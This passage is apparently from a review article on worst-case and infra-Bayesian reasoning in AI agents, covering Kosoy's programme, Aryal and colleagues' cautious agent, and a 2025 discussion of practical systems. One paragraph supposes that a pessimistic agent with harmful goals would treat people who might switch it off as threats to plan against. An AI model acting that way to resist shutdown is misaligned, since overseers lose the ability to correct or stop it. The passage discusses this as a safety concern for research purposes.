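The agent takes the risky option, as it would under minimax regret. The constants depend on the available options and, for a learning agent, on its patience.

Kosoy sees this flexibility as a reason to use worst-case reasoning as a general language for stating what we want from an agent, but admits that it is also a drawback, because a framework this general imposes few constraints. If even minimax regret counts as a form of maxmin, we learn little from knowing that an ideal agent reasons from the worst case until we also specify its beliefs.

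### An ideal agent and a safe one

Recent work on cautious AI agents mostly does not rely on the argument from learnability. Kosoy and Pathak connect their work to AI safety by arguing that AI systems that serve different people will have only partial information about each other and the world, so they need efficient ways to learn when their models are incomplete. But to support maxmin itself, they cite the usual axioms on preferences. Aryal and colleagues argue from robustness, saying that their infra-Bayesian agent loses less when its assumptions are wrong.

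In a 2025 discussion, one researcher suggested that a practical infra-Bayesian system able to compete with large language models would probably be a modified training method that made a model generalize more cautiously. It would keep the idea of pessimism about uncertainty, as some of Michael Cohen's work does, but few of the theorems. The researcher also doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to making such a system safe. Kosoy did not see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI and thought a theory of agents should come first. Kosoy hopes to use that theory to analyze threats from unaligned agents and to prove that safety methods work under stated assumptions.

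A correct theory of ideal agents would describe dangerous agents as well as safe ones. Kosoy's argument about influence starts from the question of which systems could pose a risk. Worst-case reasoning helps an agent secure its goals, whatever they are. If powerful agents tend to be pessimistic, an agent with harmful goals would be pessimistic too. It would treat people who might switch it off as part of its environment and plan for the worst they could do.

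Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent choose differently from the person it serves, even when both have the same goals. Suppose a user gives even odds to the two cases in the earlier example. The user values the risky option at 0.55 and would take it. A maxmin agent with the same payoffs would take the safe option. The designer could change the agent's payoffs until it chose as the user would, but the new payoffs would no longer describe what the user wants. This would make it harder for people to check whether the agent had learned their values correctly.

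Safety and learning can also call for different kinds of pessimism. The learners with good regret bounds are optimistic about which hypothesis is true. If an untested action might be a trap, a designer would want the agent to be pessimistic about which hypothesis is true as well, at least until a person approved a trial. This extra pessimism made disasters rare for Aryal and colleagues' agent in risky worlds but kept it from learning in safe ones.
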